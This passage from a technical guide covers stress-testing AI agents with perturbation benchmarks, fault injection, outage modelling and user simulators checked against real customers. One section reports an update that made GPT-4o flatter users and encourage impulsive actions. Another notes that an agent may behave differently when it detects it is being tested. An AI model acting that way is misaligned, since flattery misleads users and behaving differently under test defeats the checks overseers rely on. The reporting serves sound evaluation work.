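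ε and λ can each be set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. For λ, these settings represent fault rates of 0%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% per tool call. Gupta chose these rates without citing a measurement. The experiments used 20 tasks, with two runs of each, and tested λ at 0 and 0.2 and ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both now old.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and to 84.0% with rewording and tool faults together. In a separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% with only rate-limit errors. Gupta concludes that rate-limit errors do the most harm, but each percentage in this comparison comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

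Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. That drop depends on the preset rates, so a team whose tools fail on 1% of calls has no reason to assume it.

### Failures that come in outages

The fault injector in ReliabilityBench draws a new random number for every tool call, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This assumption of independence can matter more than the failure rate.

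Suppose that a task needs one successful call to the order tool, that the agent tries up to three times within a few seconds, and that an attempt has a 5% chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that all three attempts fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

Now suppose that the tool fails only during outages that outlast the retries, and that 5% of tasks fall within an outage. The first attempt still has a 5% chance of failing, but whenever it fails, both retries fail too. So 5% of tasks fail, 400 times as many as when attempts fail independently.

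Real tools are probably somewhere in between. If r is the chance that an attempt fails when the previous one failed, then all three attempts fail in 0.05 × r² of tasks.

| Chance that a retry fails (r) | Tasks in which all three attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 90% | 4.05% |
| 100% (long outages) | 5% |

The shop can estimate r from its log by finding the failed calls that the agent retried immediately and calculating the share of those retries that failed. It has to measure the 5% on first attempts, because retries inflate the count of failed calls. With long outages, 100 tasks produce 95 successful calls and 15 failed ones, so about 14% of logged calls are failures. A tester who injected independent faults at that rate would still predict that only 0.25% of tasks fail, a twentieth of the true 5%.

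To reproduce outages, the injector has to track which tools are down. If the order tool is unavailable 5% of the time and its outages last ten minutes, the injector can switch it off for ten minutes in every 200, on average, and make every call in that period fail. If the injector instead draws faults independently for each call, some faults make little sense. For example, the heavy profile in ReliabilityBench includes account suspensions, which Gupta classes as faults that a retry can't fix, but the agent's next call after a suspension would still succeed without a fault 72.5% of the time.

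The choice can also affect which agent looks better. Gupta compared ReAct, a simple design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, with Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, and Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retry logic explains the difference. Repeating a call works 82.5% of the time at the fault rate in that test, but it never works during an outage, when the better agent stops trying and tells the customer.

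### Severity

Severity needs a unit that is measurable in production. In ReliabilityBench, ε is the sum of weights for the kinds of rewording the tester applies, so a request at 0.2 is not necessarily twice as hard as one at 0.1. The steepest drop in success occurred by 0.1. The shop can't calculate ε from its inbox, but it can measure misspelt words per message, seconds of delay and days since a document changed, and draw test values from those measurements.

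The perturbation model should draw delays from the whole distribution seen in production instead of using the average. If an order tool answers in one second 99 times out of 100 and in 100 seconds the other time, the average is about two seconds. Adding a two-second delay to every test would never trigger a 30-second time limit, even though 1% of real calls exceed it.

Adding a fixed number of errors can also make a perturbation too strong. The typo generator in AgentRobustBench adds two to four typos to a request regardless of its length, and in one published example four of nine words are misspelt.

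### The point in the task

Zhou and colleagues inject every tool error at the first call so that differences in position don't confound the effect of the error.

The benchmark has 199 unperturbed tasks and 3,522 perturbed ones. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy, and the averages give each of the 21 models equal weight.

| Component | What changes | Average loss | Loss for o4-mini |
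|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions | 3 | 5 |
| Action | Duplicate or similar tools in the list | 15 | 16 |
| Reward | Misleading names and descriptions for cost or speed | 41 | 33 |
| Transition | An error in place of the first tool result | 29 | 28 |

Twenty of the models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, including two that Zhou and colleagues trained on perturbed tasks. The other is OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025. Current agents may do much better, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. But the pattern also depends on how the perturbations are grouped. Typos alone lowered scores by about 8 points on average, but the table averages them with three kinds of rewording that lowered them very little.

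The 100% rate does no harm if the tester corrects for it afterwards. If tool errors affect 5% of conversations, a 29-point loss adds about 1.5 points to the overall failure rate. The high rate also saves money, because a tester who injected errors in only 5% of conversations would need to run about 2,000 conversations to see 100 errors.

The fixed position is harder to correct for. When the first call fails, the agent has done nothing yet and can safely start again. But if the shop's refund tool issues a refund and its confirmation arrives too late, an agent that repeats the call may refund the customer twice. A test that stops at the first call won't reveal this. Natella describes a similar problem with device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware. Testers usually injected an error the first time the system called a driver function. Researchers who injected errors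 at different stages of the driver's work, such as reading data or setting up a connection, found weaknesses that appeared only at particular stages.

The shop can also use its log to decide where in a task to inject failures, by recording which tool failed and what the agent had already done. For any tool that moves money or changes an order, it should test one failure before the action takes effect and one after.

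### Combinations

The simplest way to get combinations right is to copy them from real conversations. For each test, the shop picks a conversation at random from its log, notes its language, its misspellings, the age of its documents and the state of each tool, and applies all of these conditions to the test task. The shares, severities and combinations then match the log without anyone estimating them separately. Tool faults are easiest to copy by time. If the order tool was down for the first three minutes of the real conversation, it stays down for the first three minutes of the test, however many calls the agent makes.

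Copying from the log can't produce a combination that the log lacks, and with 22 types there are 231 possible pairs, most of them rare. The shop can choose which ones to add by looking for shared causes. A big sale, for example, brings slow tools, hurried customers and a temporary returns policy. Tests that combine these conditions are worth adding even if last year's log contains only a few such conversations, but the shop should keep the results out of the forecast until it knows what share of conversations have this combination.

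### Keeping the task solvable

An agent's failure on a perturbed task is informative only if the agent could still have succeeded and the tester knew what success would look like. Gupta defines success by the state the agent leaves the system in. For a flight booking, a program checks that the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, so the agent may take different steps after a rewording if it reaches the same result. The same check works only if the rewording preserves the goal. One of the perturbations in ReliabilityBench is a correction halfway through the task, so if a customer asks for Tuesday and then says Wednesday, the program has to check for Wednesday.

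To check that their rewordings kept the original meaning, Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, compare originals with perturbed versions on a scale from 1 to 5. They sampled 50 pairs for each of four types, and 196 of the 200 were usable. Every type averaged above 4.7, and no pair scored 2 or lower, which would have meant a changed or broken request. But by the rule of three, even if a sample of 50 has no bad pairs, up to about 6% of that type's pairs could still be bad. Rewording lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average, so a few damaged tests could account for the whole loss.

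The judge did find lesser damage. In one test, "standard deviation" had become "variance measure". In another, typos had changed the names of a patient and a doctor, which the instructions prohibited. Real customers also misspell names, but the right response may then be to ask them to confirm the spelling, and a scorer that requires the correct spelling will count that as a failure.

The audit left out tests in which a language model generates extra tools. The model was instructed to give these tools different purposes from the original, but if one of them can also do the job, the scorer marks a correct choice as wrong. Several tests with misleading tool descriptions also add a preference to the request, such as for a cheap option, so an agent's lower score on those tests reflects both the changed request and the changed tool list.

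In the authorisation test, the error message says that the credentials are invalid or expired, yet an agent gets full marks for calling the correct tool again and none for giving up. In production, a second call with an expired password would also fail. One small model failed 808 of the tool-error tests. In 47% of those failures it made no second call, and it often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and to try again later, which is a reasonable answer when a password has expired.

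Before adding a perturbed task to its suite, the shop can run a scripted solution through it with the faults switched on and the agent's time and tool-call limits in force. If the script can't reach the goal, the task needs repair or a different goal. The shop should also run the agent on the unperturbed version, because some failures have nothing to do with the perturbation. The models tested in AgentRobustBench solved only 52% to 78% of the unperturbed tasks.

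Someone who hasn't seen the original request can check a reworded version by writing down what the customer wants. If that differs from the answer key, the shop should discard the test or correct the key. Some faults, such as an order database that is down all day, make the original task impossible. They still belong in the suite if they happen in production, but success then means telling the customer about the problem, opening a ticket and not promising a refund.

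## How a suite comes to test the wrong things, and how to notice

A perturbed task can be solvable and correctly scored but still test something that hardly matters in production. Such tests usually accumulate for practical reasons rather than by design, and each reason leaves traces a reviewer can look for.

### Perturbations that are easy to generate

A language model can produce a thousand typos or paraphrases in minutes, while a realistic outage may take an engineer days to build. Suites therefore tend to fill up with reworded requests, which reduced agents' accuracy far less than tool errors did in AgentRobustBench. A reviewer can spot this by counting the tests on each axis. If the axes that took the least work have the most tests, the overall pass rate mostly reflects those axes.

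The ride-hailing company Lyft tested its customer-service agent with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), a set of notes from a conference where Lyft spoke, reports that the agent succeeded in 90% of simulated conversations and then performed poorly in production. The simulated riders were polite, patient and detailed, while real ones were impatient and answered in one or two words. A summary of a Lyft talk (AI Engineer, 2026) links the problem to training language models to be helpful assistants. Lyft then trained a simulator on real riders' messages, which made the test harder and narrowed the gap between simulation and production. Neither account gives the success rate in production, so the size of the original error is unknown. Comparing the average length of simulated and real messages would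 probably have revealed the mismatch.

Tools that plant software faults also tend to plant certain kinds of fault. The OpenStack experiment by De Rosa and colleagues used a rule-based tool, ProFIPy, and two language models that the researchers had trained on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects. They made 122 changes, each to a single function. After each change, they started a virtual machine, attached a disk, wrote to it, rebooted and deleted everything. They then checked the error responses and logs, whether the disk worked, and whether the altered code had run.

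De Rosa and colleagues think the size of the changes explains why the language models caused more crashes and ProFIPy more silent failures. The language models often rewrote several statements, which could stop a service from starting. After one of ProFIPy's small changes, the service usually kept running and could pass bad data on. In the computing service, 26% of ProFIPy's faults affected another component, compared with 10% and 14% for the language models.

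Even the two language models, given the same training data and prompt, caused the same kind of failure in only 11 of the 20 functions they both altered in the computing service and 12 of the 17 in the storage service. The samples are small: one model crashed the computing service in 6 of 21 runs, which is compatible with a true share from 14% to 50%. Still, when a team relies on one injector, its results depend partly on the injector and not only on the system being tested, even if the injector was trained on real bugs.

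### Perturbations copied from another benchmark

Builders often copy axes, rates or whole test setups to compare their results with earlier ones. De Rosa and colleagues used OpenStack Pike, a release from 2017, because the original ProFIPy study had used it. That makes sense for comparing injectors, but the results are weak evidence about a current cloud service. To find copied choices, a reviewer can ask where each axis and rate came from. If they all came from other benchmarks and none came from a log or an incident, nobody has checked whether they apply.

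*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) provides evidence on whether an axis that matters in one setting matters in another. Each perturbation makes information missing, redundant or incorrect in one of four places: the user's message, the task procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions and formats. The study applied every one of these 12 combinations to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and to 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across software applications. Ten models each attempted 300 perturbed tasks per benchmark. When a perturbation removed information that the agent couldn't find elsewhere, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it.

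The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The table shows each model's loss as a percentage of its own unperturbed score.

| Model | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 15.5% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
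| GLM-5.2 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 23.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. General ability didn't predict the losses well either. DeepSeek's two models are one point apart on a published capability index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

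The most damaging perturbations also differed. On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures did the most harm of the four targets, and redundant information was the worst type, although several of the 12 combinations of target and type were about equally bad. On Toolathlon, changes to the user's message did the most harm, mainly because missing information in that message was far worse than any other combination. A team that trimmed its suite based on the APEX-Agents results might have dropped the combination that did the most harm on Toolathlon.

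Someone moving a suite to another deployment can therefore reuse the list of axes, but has to measure the failure rates again and check the severities. For example, the instructions for adding redundant text to a user's message include putting at least 300 words of backstory in front of it, which few of the shop's customers are likely to write. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so a language model invented them before removing or changing details. A shop with real conversation histories has no reason to invent any.

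The size of a change was a poor guide to how much harm it did. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool altogether lowered it by 5. This is plausibly because a false description produces no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. But each kind of change had only 19 tests, so the gap amounts to three tests.

Samples of 25 tasks leave many such questions open, especially since each model attempted each task only once. GLM-5.2 solved 4 of the 25 unperturbed Toolathlon tasks. If it had solved one fewer, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%. With ten models and this much noise, the two benchmarks could have a true rank correlation of 0.6 and still produce the order in the table. The results for individual combinations come from only five of the models. All five attempted the same 25 tasks, so adding models doesn't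 widen the range of tasks.

The experiment used the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which all the runs finished within the computing budget. This selection wasn't random and may have excluded the longest tasks. Twenty-five tests are also too few to detect rare failures reliably, since an agent that passes all of them could still fail 11% of the time. The experiment didn't measure how often any of the 12 combinations occurs in real use.

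### One component at a time

*AgentPerturb* changes one target per test so that any loss has a clear cause, which helps with diagnosis. In production, however, a fault usually spreads. In 13 of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that the researchers read in full, the agent accepted a corrupted value and carried it into later steps and the final output. In 27 of the 30, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

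*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how a fault can travel through a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug saved an HTTP error page in a cache. A language model later read the cache, mistook the error text for news, and sent the user an analysis of a "crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. Testing the logger alone or the model on clean data would not have revealed this failure.

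Wu analysed 22 incidents from eight weeks of operation in a system with 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code. Nearly every incident combined a trigger with something that spread the fault and something that hid it. The failures that lasted longest, up to 60 days, arose between components. In another case, the software looked for a file in three places, but the deployed system kept it elsewhere. The software ran in a reduced mode for five days. All the tests still passed during that time because the test files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption.

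Wu's descriptions of these incidents are more useful than the totals. The incidents can't show what share of failures the tests catch, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed for some time. Wu, who also ran the system, classified the incidents with help from an AI model but without an independent reviewer.

The shop can check for this problem by reading its incident reports. If they explain failures with phrases such as "while the saved copy was old" or "after the second retry", but each test changes only one thing, at the first step, the suite lacks combinations that have already caused trouble.

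### The deployment platform

Most agents run in *containers*, packages of software that a platform such as Docker or Kubernetes can start, stop and replace. The platform treats a container as disposable, but the agent inside it may be halfway through a refund or waiting for a manager's approval. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines what happens when agents with unfinished work run in disposable containers.

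Researchers compared the documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with that of container platforms and derived 14 guarantees that a deployment should provide. They then checked 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 that need to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the container restarts and 41.5% when an update replaces the container. Among 56 systems that pause for human input, 23 would lose the paused task on a restart.

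Shutdowns are another omitted condition. LangGraph's production server allows 180 seconds for running work to finish after a stop signal, but Docker kills the container after 10 seconds by default. Mastouri and colleagues could check this setting in eight deployments, and all eight used the 10-second default.

To test these findings, they ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced or killed the containers. For example, they replayed a stored conversation, restarted the container, then asked a question about the conversation and checked whether the earlier messages still reached the model. Of 16 failures they had predicted from the files, 14 occurred. The other two were predicted for one system, whose container image had safeguards that its repository didn't show.

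The 12 systems were chosen to cover as many guarantees as possible, so the result of 14 out of 16 does not estimate accuracy across all 433. The percentages for the 433 describe systems as their developers publish them, and companies that run them may change the settings. But the shop can run the same tests on its own agent with a few standard commands.

On two systems, an interrupted task resumed and finished between 10 and 221 seconds later, but it repeated the interrupted step. If that step issues a refund, the customer could be refunded twice. The researchers observed repeated calls to the language model, not repeated payments, so the shop would have to test its own refund tool.

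This axis matters more when tasks last longer. Suppose the shop updates its agent five times a week, at times unrelated to its traffic. A ten-minute conversation has about a 0.5% chance of overlapping an update (5 × 10 minutes, divided by the 10,080 minutes in a week). A refund that waits two days for approval will span an average of 1.4 updates. If every test starts with a fresh process and ends within minutes, the suite can't show how updates affect that refund.

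### Failures that company tests missed

AI companies have published several accounts of failures that users noticed before internal tests detected them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers three infrastructure bugs that made answers from its Claude models worse during August and early September. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes made the software skip the most likely next word, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

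The missing axis was the serving setup, meaning the hardware, its configuration and the routing of requests. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect may also have been too small to detect. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so it could add at most 0.8 points to the overall failure rate. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a 20% failure rate, chance alone can move the result by about 2.5 points either way. Testing each server type separately would have been much more likely to catch the bug.

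The share of affected requests also understated the effect on users. It peaked at 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Once one of a user's requests went there, later ones were likely to follow.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

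The missing axis was the kind of conversation in which agreement does harm, such as one with an angry user or a user seeking personal advice. A suite would also have needed a way to score excessive agreement. The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had used to train the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

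Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a more recent case. To save costs, engineers had made the software delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change passed code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by employees, and finding the cause took over a week. The missing axis was idle time, and a test would have needed several turns after the break to show the full effect.

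The same account describes an instruction that limited the length of answers. It passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. The original tests covered the right change, but on too few kinds of task.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar investigation of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The team found no single large cause of users' complaints, but results were slightly worse on some older hardware. Results also declined when the software summarised a long conversation several times, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. One of the team's first steps was to move all OpenAI employees to the setup that outside users had. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026. If complaints rise while staff notice nothing, a good first check is whether staff and users have different setups.

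### Checks that need no production data

The following checks can identify useless or misleading axes from the suite's own results, but they can't reveal an axis that nobody thought to include.

When every system passes on an axis, the perturbation may be harmless or too mild, or the test may be broken. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and so could never fail. A builder can increase the severity until some system fails, or break the agent on purpose and see whether the test fails. It also helps to look at token use before dropping an axis. In *AgentPerturb*, successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, although the median hardly changed. A few runs with very high token use caused the increase, and the pass rate doesn't show them.

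*Axes that duplicate one another.* If two axes make the same systems fail on the same tasks, the suite counts one weakness twice. The names of the axes are a poor guide to whether they overlap. Of the 66 pairs of combinations of target and type in *AgentPerturb*, the most similar were missing context and incorrect user messages, which share neither a target nor a type. Their correlation was 0.66, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.81. Pairs with the same target averaged 0.45, and pairs that shared neither averaged 0.39.

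A correlation of 0.66 may look too low for duplicates, but random variation between runs lowers it. The builder can estimate the effect by running each axis twice and correlating it with itself. The corrected value is

corrected correlation = r(A, B) / √(r(A, A) × r(B, B))

If each axis correlates with its own rerun at only 0.7, then correcting the 0.66 correlation between the two axes for noise gives 0.66 / 0.7 = 0.94, and they are nearly interchangeable for the systems tested. The builder could then run one of them less often. Dropping it completely is riskier, since the next version of the agent may handle the two differently.

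*Some faults are never triggered.* A broken order tool has no effect on an agent that never calls it. If 40% of the tests on that axis end without a call to the tool, an overall failure rate of 6% could mean a 10% failure rate in the tests that do call it. Every test should therefore record whether the fault reached the agent. In the OpenStack experiment, the altered code never ran in 6 of the 122 cases, and in another 51 it ran without visible failure. De Rosa and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system had tolerated those 51 faults, the routine had missed their effects, or the altered code was equivalent to the original.

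*Failures that only one generator produces.* A builder can have two generators perturb the same tasks and compare the kinds of failure they cause as well as the number. If one causes only immediate crashes, its changes are probably too large. But an unusual failure can be a real discovery. A change that one language model made to OpenStack caused the system to report an unusable disk as attached, and the problem appeared only when there was an attempt to write to the disk. Someone who knows the system has to decide whether such a fault could plausibly occur.

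*AgentPerturb* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose the targets and types of its perturbations, and also tested it as one of its ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the second-smallest loss on APEX-Agents but a middling one on Toolathlon, so there is no clear sign that it had an advantage. Repeating the test with perturbations chosen by another company's model would check for one better than the existing scores can.

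## Checking whether perturbed inputs resemble real ones

To compare generated inputs with real ones, the shop needs a sample of each, such as 400 conversations from its log and 400 from a user simulator. It can compare measured features of the two samples, train a classifier to tell them apart, or replace the simulator with real people and see whether the agent's results change. Researchers have tried all three methods on user simulators, so most of the evidence below comes from studies of those simulators.

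### Comparing features

A feature is anything a program can measure in both samples, such as words per message or the share of messages containing "please". *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the AgentRobustBench team) compared 31 simulators with people on such features. It used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop in which a language model normally plays the customer. For the comparison, 451 people played the customer on the same 165 tasks as the simulators.

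For each feature, they took the simulator's average M and the people's average H and calculated a Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the averages are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

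The coefficient exaggerates differences in rare features. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so this feature scores 0 even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point.

Because it uses averages, the coefficient also ignores how much messages vary. Suppose half of the shop's customers write 2 words and half write 20, while the simulator always writes 11. The averages match, so the score is 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would reveal the difference:

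D = largest value of |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)| over all x

Here F(x) is the share of messages with at most x words. Half of the real messages have at most 10 words and none of the simulated ones do, so D is 0.5.

Two real samples also differ somewhat by chance, so the shop should first compare real conversations with each other. Zhou and colleagues collected three batches of real conversations, each from different people. On communication style, the batches scored 87.4 against one another, while the best of the 16 simulators in the main comparison scored 60.8. The shop can split its log in half by customer to get such a baseline. Splitting by message would put the same customer in both halves and make them look too similar.

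A feature comparison misses differences in anything nobody measured. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers wrote messages of similar length to those of people in the United States (13.4 words versus about 12.5), but were polite about twice as often. Features can also occur at the right rates but in the wrong combinations. A simulator may produce the right share of typos and the right share of angry messages, but never an angry message with typos.

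### Training a classifier

A classifier can look for differences that nobody listed. The shop trains it on labelled real and simulated conversations and tests it on others. If half of the test conversations are real, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

a = (1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all properties a conversation could have, between the probability that a real conversation has the property and the probability that a simulated one does. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so an accuracy of a shows only that TV is at least 2a − 1. Accuracy near 50% therefore means that this classifier did not distinguish the two kinds of conversation, but another one might. With 200 test conversations, chance can move the accuracy about 7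 points either way.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google in *ConvApparel*. They used 4,146 conversations between paid participants and an AI clothes-shopping assistant, plus 3,549 conversations from three simulators. One simulator had only written instructions, another also saw similar real conversations as examples, and the third was a model fine-tuned on real conversations. A language model without special training told real from simulated with 57% accuracy, when always answering "real" would have scored about 54%. After training, it reached 99%. Even a simple classifier using only single words and pairs of words reached 92%.

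The team also trained a classifier on real conversations and conversations from the simulator that had only instructions. Its accuracy was 47.6% when tested on the fine-tuned simulator, but a classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator's own conversations identified them perfectly. A classifier therefore has to be trained on output from the generator it is meant to check. Otherwise, testers could wrongly conclude that the generator is indistinguishable from people.

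A classifier can be highly accurate by relying on a difference that doesn't matter. In the 50-task test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini put a dash in 59% of its messages, while people did so in 1.7% of theirs. A classifier could get most of its accuracy from dashes, which may have no effect on the agent. The shop can remove the dashes from both samples and retrain the classifier to see what else differs.

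All three simulators in ConvApparel looked almost equally artificial to the trained classifier, which gave their conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human, but some were more useful than others. Human participants who talked to a deliberately bad assistant reported more frustration than those who talked to the good one. The two simulators that had learned only from conversations with the good assistant also became more frustrated with the bad one and accepted fewer of its recommendations. The third simulator, which had only instructions, adapted less realistically. A language model scored the simulators' frustration and tended to exaggerate the difference between the assistants, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

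This ability matters in a stress suite because injected faults make the agent slower and less helpful. A simulator that resembles customers only when everything goes well is poorly suited to those tests. The agent may also behave differently if it detects from the artificial style that it is being tested. OpenAI measures this as part of its work on forecasting failure rates.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

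A substitution test shows whether a difference between simulated and real inputs changes the results. The shop keeps the tasks, agent, tools and scoring the same and changes only whether a person or the simulator plays the customer. The simulator's overall error is the agent's success rate with the simulator minus its success rate with people. The same approach works for tools, and OpenAI has tested simulated tool responses.

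Errors on easy and hard tasks can cancel out in that figure. The *outcome calibration error* avoids this by sorting tasks into groups of similar difficulty and averaging the size of the error in each group:

ECE = Σ w_b |s_b(people) − s_b(simulator)|

Here s_b is the agent's success rate in group b, and w_b is the group's share of the tasks or conversations.

Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each score from 0 to 5 out of 5. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

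The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers. The overall gap was less than 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

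| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two US dialect groups is statistically significant even after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The differences in success between countries are not significant. Each country group had about 40 people, or about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would probably have a calibration error of around 7 points by chance. That makes the order of India, Kenya and Nigeria uncertain.

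Part of the error at the extremes comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that GPT-4o solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and it would then count as a 0% task. Its success rate would tend to rise in any new set of runs, whoever played the customer. The 50.0% also results from the selection, because three tasks at each level from 0% to 100% must average 50%. Running the simulator again on the 18 chosen tasks and comparing the new scores with those from human customers would give a fairer estimate.

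A substitution test can also miss a change in why the agent fails. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, for instance because the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A team that read only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

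### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined features and results into a single score, the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E) / 6

The average Dice coefficients cover communication style (D1), the way customers give information (D2), clarification (D3), and reactions to errors (D4). The ECE is a fraction here. E measures how closely a language model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings, and it is 100 minus the average difference on a 100-point scale. The table compares DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, with GPT-4o and with the agreement between groups of people.

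| Component | People against people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

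Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and outcome calibration for only 0.6. GPT-4o's style was much less human than DeepSeek's, but its calibration error was slightly lower, at 0.096, and not far above the 0.081 between groups of people. So at least some visible differences in style seem to have little effect on the agent's success rate. A shop that wants to forecast failures should look at the calibration error first, since sounding more natural is enough to raise a simulator's index.

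The success rates show whether simulators made the task easier or harder for the agent, which the calibration error does not. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators were too cooperative, offering complete information early and responding to the agent's mistakes with polite alternatives. In one task, a person needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o, acting as the user, needed three. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators built to imitate users or humans than with people, which the researchers attribute to difficulty in following the task instructions.

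Telling a simulator to be less cooperative doesn't reliably help. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, it became less polite, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while people did so in only 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator only to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

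### Why the two studies disagree about direction

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make the agent look too good. Seshadri and colleagues found the same on moderately difficult tasks but the opposite on the hardest ones. Some of the disagreement comes from how each team sorted tasks by difficulty. If a task is rated hardest because the agent never succeeds with the simulator, the agent's success rate with people can only be equal or higher. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so chance failures with one simulator hardly affected a task's difficulty level.

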